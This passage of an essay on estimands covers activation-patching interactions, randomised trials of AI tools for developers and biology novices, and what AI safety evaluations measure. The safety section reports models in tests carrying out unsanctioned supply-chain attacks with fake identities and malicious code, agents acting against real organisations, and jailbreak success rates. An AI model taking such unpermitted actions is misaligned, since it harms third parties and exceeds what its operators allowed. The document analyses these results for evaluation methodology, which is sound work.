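L5H5 has the opposite pattern. It helps signal that a name is repeated, which is useful only if later heads can act on the signal. Even if the signal reaches the Name Movers in a corrupted run, the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy, so denoising finds almost no effect. All nine heads that detect the repetition rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising.

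The table gives averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the variation in the pure effect between prompts was larger than the effect's average size, so the table is a poor guide to any single prompt.

### Patching several heads at once

Researchers usually choose a group of components by scoring each one separately, but these scores don't reliably predict the group's effect. Noising either input of the OR gate alone has no effect, while noising both has an effect of 1. For the AND gate, the separate effects add up to 2, but the joint effect is only 1.

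In GPT-2 small, ablating the circuit's 26 heads with activations from the corrupted prompt lowered the gap between the right and wrong names by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Ablating them lowered the gap by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. So these heads pushed the model towards the right name in the first case and towards the wrong name in the second.

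A faithfulness test ablates only the heads outside the circuit, so it measures the 1.44 but does not show that the same heads have the opposite effect when the circuit fails.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from known programs with a tool called Tracr. A method could confuse natural with pure effects and still score perfectly on 99 of 129 such programs, because the interaction was zero to within rounding for every component and input in those 99. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so effects mostly add up.

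### Why not remove the interaction?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against eliminating INT, even if it contaminates the usual measure, because each way of doing so has a drawback. Switching to pure effects misses eight of the nine heads that detect repetition. Making the prompts nearly identical makes the two rankings more similar, but noising then ranks all four Induction Heads, including L5H5, outside its top 26. Testing every combination of heads would control for interactions, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

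They recommend reporting the interaction alongside the effect, as epidemiologists do. In one study they cite, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older people, which a single average would have hidden. In a model, a large interaction indicates that a component's effect depends on the prompt or on other components. Someone who already does noising has the clean and corrupted runs, so she needs only one more patched run per component.

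This seems right as a reporting rule, but working out what a head does from its interaction is harder. The Name Movers and the four backups that most resemble them have negative interactions. Knocking out the Name Movers barely changed the effect of three of those backups, so a negative interaction is weak evidence that a backup takes over when the Name Movers fail. Another backup, L10H2, had a small interaction of −0.07, yet knocking out the Name Movers raised its effect from +0.05 to +0.31. The Induction Heads and Negative Name Movers both have positive interactions despite doing very different jobs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check their interpretations only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by other means.

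### Does an effect survive a change upstream?

INT compares a model in which everything else is clean with one in which everything else is corrupted. Someone who wants to reuse a measurement usually has a narrower question: if patching head B changes the output by 0.5, will it still do so after an earlier head, A, has changed? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that this generally cannot be determined by patching one head at a time.

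Suppose each head outputs a single number, both numbers are 0 on the clean prompt, and B normally copies A. Here are two possible explanations of the model's output:

- Output = b
- Output = b + 5a(b − a)

Patching A or B alone can't distinguish the two formulas. If a researcher patches A, B copies the new value, so b − a is 0 and the formulas give the same output. If she patches only B, a is 0 and they agree again. But if she holds A at 1 and moves B from 0 to 2, the output rises by 2 under the first formula and by 12 under the second.

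The remedy is to force both heads at once. Let Y(u, v) be the output with A forced to u and B forced to v, and let 0 stand for a head's clean output. With A forced to u, moving B from its clean output to v has the effect

E(u) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)

The four-point transport contrast is the difference between this and B's effect when A is clean:

T = E(u) − E(0)

If T is zero, the effect carries over. In the example it is 12 − 2 = 10 under the second formula.

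Kadu and colleagues first asked how much evidence single patching provides about such interactions in real models. They examined 185 runs, each with one pair of attention layers, in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each run, they used the way one layer's output responded to the other's to predict which interaction single patching would be worst at detecting. In 171 runs, the mean square of the difference this interaction would make was more than ten times as large when they patched both layers together as it was under single patching. The result describes the sensitivity of the experiments and does not show that the models contained such interactions or that any effect survived an upstream change.

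They tested that directly on the indirect-object circuit, pairing S-Inhibition Heads with Name Movers. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. This figure is a root mean square over 256 combinations of forced outputs, but the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%.

Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication and ran it on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The contrast met both size limits in all eight templates. One limit was fairly loose, since a change of about 6% of the typical effect could have met it. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of the control contrasts were too close to numerical noise. They therefore still call the overall result exploratory.

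The small percentage is compatible with L9H9's large interaction because INT changes everything else in the model, whereas this test changed one earlier head. S-Inhibition Heads also work mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and so what they output. The test blocked this effect by fixing the Name Mover's output. The result shows that the effects of the two heads' outputs are nearly additive when both outputs are fixed, but not that the heads work independently.

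Kadu and colleagues end with a reporting checklist:

- State which kinds of mechanism are under consideration, and how the analysis will summarise activations, before using the outputs to adjust either.
- Record the internal states that the patches produced as well as the outputs.
- Compare patching designs over the same range of values. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching appeared to constrain some interaction less well than single patching did, but with matched ranges this happened in only 9.
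- Test a fitted model on combinations that researchers have actually run. A model fitted to the single-patch data predicted the contrasts with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while a prediction of zero was off by 0.010.
- Before claiming that an effect carries over, say which states the claim covers and what size of change would count against it. Then run the four-point contrast and measure the numerical noise.
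- Allow for the fact that runs with shared prompts or heads are not independent.

### Why patching and ablation can disagree

A component can look important under patching and dispensable under ablation even when there is no interaction at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model whose score is a plain sum of its components' contributions. A positive score means one answer and a negative score means the other. Suppose there are two components:

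| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Component 2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Score | +2 | −1 |

Patching component 1's output from input A into a run on input B raises the score from −1 to +0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating component 1 on input B removes its contribution of −0.5, so the score rises only to −0.5 and the answer stays the same. The results are the same for component 2. Patching suggests that either component controls the answer, while ablation suggests that neither is needed.

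In this model, patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while ablating it changes the score by the size of its contribution on one input. Neither quantity limits the other. For example, patching a component that contributed +5 on both inputs would leave the score unchanged, but ablating it would change the score by 5. Noising and denoising agree perfectly here because the score is a sum, so correcting for INT would not remove the disagreement between patching and ablation.

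Khemais found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on a lookup task, though real networks are not plain sums. Patching one MLP block changed the answer in 85% of cases, and in the median case it moved the score slightly past the other input's score. The model still answered correctly 57% of the time after Khemais ablated the main directions in which that block's output differed between the inputs.

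A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), reports mixed results for the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It compares the two methods on circuits found separately for five pairs of names. The gap between the methods' effects was nearly four times as large for Anna and Mike as for Lucy and Sam. For Lucy and Sam, however, patching the circuit recovered only 67% of the behaviour, so the search probably missed part of the mechanism.

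*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) uses the disagreement to work out what a component carries. It subtracts the effect of zeroing a component's output from the effect of swapping in the component's output from another prompt. A positive result means that the wrong information does more damage than no information. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block ranked first of 24 attention and MLP blocks on this measure for factual questions, but between 9th and 13th on three standard importance scores. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's top answer was "Yahoo". Swapping in that block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" to 95th place.

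They then varied the prompt that supplied the replacement. On their scale, the swap had an effect of 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as "is owned by"). The effect fell to 0.081 when the prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject, so the block mostly carries information about the prompt's relation. The pattern was reversed for the attention heads in layer 9, where sharing a subject cut the effect from 0.067 to 0.014 and sharing a relation made little difference.

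## What do trials of people using AI estimate?

Researchers can measure how AI affects the people who use it by running a randomised trial, in which they give some people an AI tool, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do. The clinical framework applies directly because some people ignore the tool they were offered and some in the control group find their own, much as patients stop a drug or take a rescue medicine.

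AI companies often call these trials "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes 33 guidelines for them, avoids the term because it presupposes that AI helps.

### Offering a tool and using it

The guidelines distinguish three effects. The average treatment effect compares the average outcome if everyone got the treatment with the average outcome if everyone got the control. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being offered access. The complier average causal effect is the effect on people who use the tool because they were given access.

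Suppose 30% of the people with access to a tool succeed at a task, compared with 24% of those without, and half of the people with access use it. The intention-to-treat effect is 6 percentage points. If access did nothing for the people who ignored the tool, the whole difference comes from the other half, so the effect on users is

(30 − 24) / 0.5 = 12 points

Comparing users with non-users would give a different answer. Suppose 40% of users and 20% of non-users succeed, a gap of 20 points. Because of randomisation, about half of the control group would also have ignored the tool if offered it, and about 20% of them should succeed. The control group averages 24%, so the would-be users in it must succeed 28% of the time. The tool therefore raised users' success rate by 12 points, from 28% to 40%. The other 8 points of the gap exist because the people who chose to use the tool were more likely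 to succeed anyway.

The figure of 12 depends on several assumptions:

- Access affects people only through use. If it comes with training that raises non-users' success by 2 points, they account for 1 of the 6 points. The gain among users is then 10, and some of that may come from the training too.
- Nobody in the control group uses a similar tool. If 10% do, access changed the rate of use by 40 points instead of 50, and the effect is 15 points for the people whose use depended on access. This also assumes that access put nobody off.
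- People in one group don't affect the other. If users share AI-written answers with the control group and raise its success rate from 22% to 24%, the true effects are 8 and 16 points.
- "Use" includes any use that could help. The guidelines suggest defining compliance in advance, for example as using the tool for more than 80% of tasks. If only 30% of people with access meet that threshold, the formula gives 20 points, because it credits heavy users with what lighter users gained.

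Even if all this holds, the 12-point effect doesn't apply to people who ignored the tool. Since 20% of them succeeded without it, using it could have changed their success rate by anything from −20 to +80 points. The average effect of making everybody use the tool therefore lies between −4 and +46 points.

A company deciding whether to offer the tool to its staff needs the intention-to-treat effect of 6, while somebody who would certainly use it is more interested in the complier effect of 12. The guidelines recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis, which is sensible because it needs fewer assumptions. But they call the complier effect a "sensitivity check", which is confusing because a sensitivity analysis in the clinical guideline keeps the estimand the same. The two numbers estimate different effects, as the guidelines' own glossary acknowledges, so the gap between them is no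 sign that either is fragile.

The effect of an AI tool on people who adopt it can be much larger than its average effect on everyone given access. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of the coding assistant Copilot at three companies, with 4,867 developers in total. It reports that Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26% among developers who adopted it, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. At Microsoft, where the estimate was 27%, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails later raised this to 42.5%. A 27% gain among adopters would mean an average gain across everyone with access of about 2% if 8.5% adopted the tool, and about 12% if 42.5% did.

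Two details of these trials bear on the assumptions above. At Accenture, the developers with access to Copilot also received training, and managers encouraged them to use it. The analysis also gives more weight to periods when adoption differed most between the groups. Cui and colleagues point out that this weighting changes the estimand if Copilot's effect changed over time.

### Experienced developers, with AI and without

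Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source software projects. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, so the researchers randomised tasks and not people. The trial's estimand has these attributes:

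- Treatment: permission to use any AI tool, against a ban on generative AI. When developers used AI, it was mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.
- Population: tasks that experienced developers chose to submit, on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average.
- Variable: the time developers reported spending, including changes after other people reviewed the code.
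- Intercurrent events: developers sometimes did without AI when they could use it, and occasionally used it when they could not. The main analysis compares tasks by assigned condition, which is a treatment policy strategy.
- Summary: the percentage change in average time,

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

Allowing AI increased the time the work took by an estimated 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them, since people have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and these developers got even the direction of the effect wrong.

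Low use of AI doesn't explain the result. Developers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings the researchers labelled. If permission to use AI didn't affect how long those tasks took, and they were otherwise about as long as the rest, AI slowed developers by about 23% on the tasks where they used it. The instructions also told developers that they didn't have to use AI if they expected it not to help, so in target trial terms, those who didn't use it were still following the assigned strategy.

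The choice of estimator made more difference. The raw averages show a slowdown of 34%. Becker and colleagues report 19% because their regression adjusts for each task's predicted difficulty, and the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed condition. But the regression uses the logarithm of time, so it averages proportional changes, while S compares average hours. Suppose AI doubles the time for a one-hour task and halves it for a ten-hour task. On the log scale the two changes cancel, but total time falls from 11 hours to 7. The two measures agree if AI changes the time for every task by the same proportion. Other estimators gave similar slowdowns, so this probably isn't a serious problem for the trial.

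### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in time was −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%).

METR thinks developers probably got more benefit from AI by early 2026, but calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The difference between +19% and −18% can't be attributed to AI's progress alone, because the mix of developers and tasks also changed. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.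 METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip, which is a different problem from holding them back beforehand. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was disallowed. A hypothetical developer has ten equally common kinds of task. Six kinds take 2 hours with or without AI, and four take 3 hours with it and 20 without.

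| What the developer does | Average with AI | Average without AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes everything | 2.4 hours | 9.2 hours | −74% |
| Holds back the four hard kinds | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0% |
| Submits everything, but drops the hard kinds when AI is disallowed | 2.4 hours | 2 hours | +20% |

In the second row, zero is correct for the remaining tasks, but those are the tasks on which AI makes no difference. In the third row, the two averages cover different kinds of task, so AI appears to slow the developer down although it never does. This is the same mistake as comparing only the patients who stayed on a drug, and a bigger trial would not fix the problem in either row.

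METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. It is considering several other designs, some of which would change the estimand. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but the estimate would apply to tasks that researchers picked. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce selection among tasks, but would probably deter even more people from joining.

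Developers' performance in the control condition may also change over time. One of the first trial's authors noted, in a comment that Willison reproduced on his blog, that long experience with AI might make developers worse at working without it. The measured speed-up would then grow even if they worked no faster with AI than before.

### Novices in a laboratory

A main worry about AI and biology is that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four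 hours of training in using language models before randomisation, so the comparison excludes the effect of that training.

The main variable was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The summary measure was the ratio of these rates, 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

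That interval includes both a three-quarters cut in success and more than a doubling, so the trial is poor evidence that language models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They estimate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

They then fitted a statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks:

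| Quantity | Analysis | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence | Direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core sequence | Pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Success at a typical task of this kind | Pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first two rows have the same estimand but different estimators. The pooled model also uses data from tasks on which people with language models did somewhat better. This narrows the interval but relies on the tasks being related as the model assumes. The third row has a different estimand because it concerns a task that nobody in the trial attempted. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Even so, people with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which is consistent with a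 modest benefit.

The intercurrent events were dropping out, missing sessions and not using the models. The main analysis kept everyone in their assigned group, while a per-protocol analysis kept only the 128 people who met the attendance requirement. On one individual task, the ratio of success rates was 1.25 in the main analysis (P = 0.059) and 1.28 in the per-protocol analysis (P = 0.025). The estimate hardly changed, but the P value fell below the usual threshold for significance. The per-protocol analysis is also less reliable, because random assignment didn't determine who kept attending. It doesn't estimate the effect on people who used the models either, because it selected participants mainly by attendance.

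Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and heavier users were not clearly more successful on the one task the researchers checked. The researchers take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but the evidence is weak because people who are struggling may ask for more help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect: novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two results are compatible, because these participants worked on biology problems at a computer and did no laboratory work. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so an estimate of what AI adds to a novice can be well below what the AI can do.

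*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should give up on statistical power and describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. The proposal is understandable, since nine successes among 153 people are too few to estimate an effect precisely. But a description of people using AI doesn't show how they would have done without it, so these studies still need a control group to support conclusions about risk.

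### Which outcome?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. After developers adopted AI tools, their lines of code rose about seventeenfold. Commits (saved bundles of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and software releases rose by 30%. New apps became more common in app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

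The 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases are not quite comparable, because only the first includes the effect of autonomous agents, which work without supervision. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot release software directly. Without the agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work, such as reviewing code, that AI had not sped up as much.

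This study was observational. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The estimand is therefore the effect on people who chose to adopt, and estimating it requires assuming that the matched developers had similar prospects. A developer who adopted AI when starting a big project would violate that assumption. Tests with non-AI coding tools offer some reassurance.

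Time saved can also be a misleading outcome, because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The task went ten times faster, but if she would never have built the chart by hand, she spent an extra hour to get it and saved no time. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. This is a better question, but the answers still depend on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI.

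### Compared with what?

The guidelines ask researchers to name the comparator, which could be no AI, an older tool or a different AI system. If, in the earlier example, 10% of people succeed with no internet, 24% with web search, 28% with last year's model and 30% with the new one, the new model's effect is 20, 6 or 2 percentage points, depending on the comparator. The comparison with web search shows what AI adds to freely available information. For a company deciding whether to release the new model while last year's stays available, the relevant effect is only 2 points. But if each new model is compared only with the previous one, ten releases could add 20 points in total without any comparison showing more than 2.

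Web search is also becoming a less stable comparator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI-generated search summaries as well as the AI companies' websites. The METR trial allowed search engines in both conditions, including any AI they contained, so "without AI" meant slightly different things in the two trials.

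### What an average can hide

The average effect can be near zero even if the effect on a few people is large. Suppose 2% of people know enough biology that AI raises their chance of success from 10% to 60%, while everyone else gains nothing. The average effect is 1 percentage point. A trial with 77 people per group would include one or two of these people in each, so it would almost certainly miss the effect.

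Hong and colleagues found no differences between kinds of participant, but they could check only one task because too few people succeeded at the others. They excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their estimand concerns beginners, and they warn against using the result to estimate worst-case risk. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably more capable.

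Skilled people may not gain the most, either. In the Copilot trial at Microsoft, newer employees increased their output by 27% to 39% and longer-serving employees by 8% to 13%, depending on the measure, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out equal effects. According to the guidelines, testing for such differences takes about four times as many participants as testing for an average effect.

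For catastrophic misuse, the more relevant quantity may be the chance that anybody succeeds. If N people try independently and each has a probability p of success, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 people, increasing each person's chance of success, p, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 26%. The average success rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points, and a trial the size of Hong's would most likely record no successes in either group.

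## What does a safety test estimate about a model in use?

Many safety tests have no human participants, but the attributes of a clinical estimand still apply. Testers give a model tasks, score what it does and publish a number, such as the share of tasks it completed. The population is the set of tasks or situations the testers sampled from. The treatment is the whole system under test, including the model's instructions, tools, safeguards, computing budget and number of attempts. The variable is the outcome they score, and the summary is how they combine the scores. Intercurrent events include the model cheating, running out of budget or suspecting it is in a test.

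Three targets are easy to mix up:

- Capability is what a model can do when testers work hard to get its best performance. They call this work elicitation.
- Propensity is how often a model does something in ordinary use.
- Unsuspecting behaviour is how often it would do that thing if it never suspected a test.

The last two differ because a model may wrongly suspect a test while doing real work.

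Three published figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra estimate different quantities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had the model attack a simulated company network, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it succeeded in every completed run. In a second test, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything it had no permission to attack. Other language models simulated the surroundings, so no real systems were at risk. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the rate of these attacks and describes the model creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects. OpenAI's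 *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first measures capability with the safeguards off. The second is closer to propensity, but only for cybersecurity tests with the blocking filters off, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would attack anything while fixing a company's website. The third is for a model trained to refuse, and it counts each request separately. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts.

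A capability test can also reveal a propensity by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times in 2026, with several models, open internet access and some filters disabled. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This is strong evidence that models sometimes take such action. But the 8% rate is an average across the models AISI happened to be testing, on one challenge, so it doesn't estimate any single model's propensity in ordinary use.

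### A network with no planted way in

AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a practice target for attacks. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can discover and exploit an attack path on their own in such a network. The models started on an attacker's computer with no login details for the company and had to recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password.

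*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

These numbers estimate success rates under particular test conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists most of those conditions, taken from the technical report. The right-hand column gives a judgement about whether each one raises or lowers the success rate.

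| Condition | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Raises it, compared with public use |
| Automated protection on the machines, but no person or AI responding to attacks | Raises it |
| A router error let the models fake connections from inside the network | Raises it |
| Credential Guard, a Windows defence for stored passwords, was off | Raises it |
| No real users or neglected old systems | Probably lowers it, since attackers often exploit both |
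| No human help, and tools and budgets that AISI could have improved | Lowers it |

Whether the router error makes the result wrong depends on the estimand. AISI meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the error let them skip that step. The result of 12 out of 12 may therefore be too high as an estimate of success from the intended starting point, but it needs no correction if the estimand is success for an attacker who already has the access the error gave. AISI could measure the difference by fixing the router and running the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error alone did not make the network easy.

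Counting only completed runs also involves a choice about how to treat unfinished ones. A run that ends because a server crashed is missing data, but one that ends because the model used up its budget is a failure if the estimand is success within that budget.

If every run has the same chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs put that chance between 74% and 100%, with 95% confidence. This interval applies only to further runs on Zero Energy. AISI tested one network, so its data can't give a margin of error for other networks. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, and AISI says networks without them are unusual today.

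AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. The rating describes capability, so testing without safeguards was appropriate. A claim about what the public can do with these models would need a test with the safeguards on, and a claim about well-defended companies would need a test with defenders who respond.

The estimate also depends on the token budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes an earlier AISI measure of cyber ability that allowed models 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, nearly thirty times as many. A model that looks incapable with the smaller budget might succeed with the larger one.

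### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the longest horizon among public models is up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also estimates that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

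The figure describes how hard a task is, and not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains the method as METR applied it to an earlier set of tasks, notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve:

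P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had that slope, its horizons at other levels of reliability would be:

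| Required chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row only illustrates the formula. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and the result would be sensitive to a few broken ones. But the spread across the rows shows why the estimand should include the success threshold. A 50% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can easily retry, but probably not for a company that plans to leave a model unsupervised.

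GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task of that length. It also doesn't mean that the model completes half of all tasks of that length.

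Some people give up on a task, which is an intercurrent event in the human baseline too. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours and a third gives up after 20, the recorded length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter, which lowers the measured horizon. But METR's professionals are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer in METR's comparison, so they probably take longer than an expert who already knows the code, which would raise the horizon.

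The tasks are self-contained problems that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who share METR's graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference on its page, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

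### One attempt or the best of thirty

The choice of summary statistic can change a result as much as the choice of tasks. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range with 32 steps. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts (30%), but finished an average of 22 steps (69%). The completion rate matters more to a company worried about a complete takeover, while the average number of steps is more useful for noticing progress before any model completes the attack.

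Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives two scores for the same set of unusual biology questions: 0.48 when averaged over all answers, and 0.79 when only the best of 30 answers to each question counts. Anthropic treats the average as the more faithful measure because someone who wanted to misuse the answers couldn't tell which of the 30 was right. That argument is sensible, but it depends on the user rather than the model. In cybersecurity, an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, so the best-of-30 score would be more faithful there. For a task on acquiring and producing viruses, the same card reports the best of five attempts.

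How much retrying helps depends on whether a model's failures are random. Suppose a model succeeds in half of all attempts. If every task is a coin toss, the model solves 98% of tasks at least once in six attempts. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, it still solves 50%. With a mixture like GPT-5's, and even odds on the middle third, it solves about 66%. "Solved at least once" and "average success rate" are different estimands, and calculating one from the other requires results for individual tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses both, reporting an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests and 20 of 22 challenges solved at least once on another.

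The same point affects the margin of error. Running 50 tasks six times each gives 300 results. If every run were a coin toss, the standard error of the success rate would be 2.9 percentage points. If each task gave the same result every time, it would be 7.1 points, because the extra runs would add no information. Treating all 300 runs as independent may therefore give an interval less than half as wide as it should be for the wider population of tasks.

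Long tasks are especially scarce. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had estimated the human times for many of them instead of measuring them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

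### Does the score measure what its name suggests?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A set of computational biology tasks in the Sonnet 4.5 card partly lacks it. The tasks were meant to show whether a model could analyse a new pathogen, but models could score very highly on some of them by finding published answers or remembering them from training. Anthropic acknowledges that such scores don't reflect the risk it had in mind. The test still accurately estimated success at those tasks by any route.

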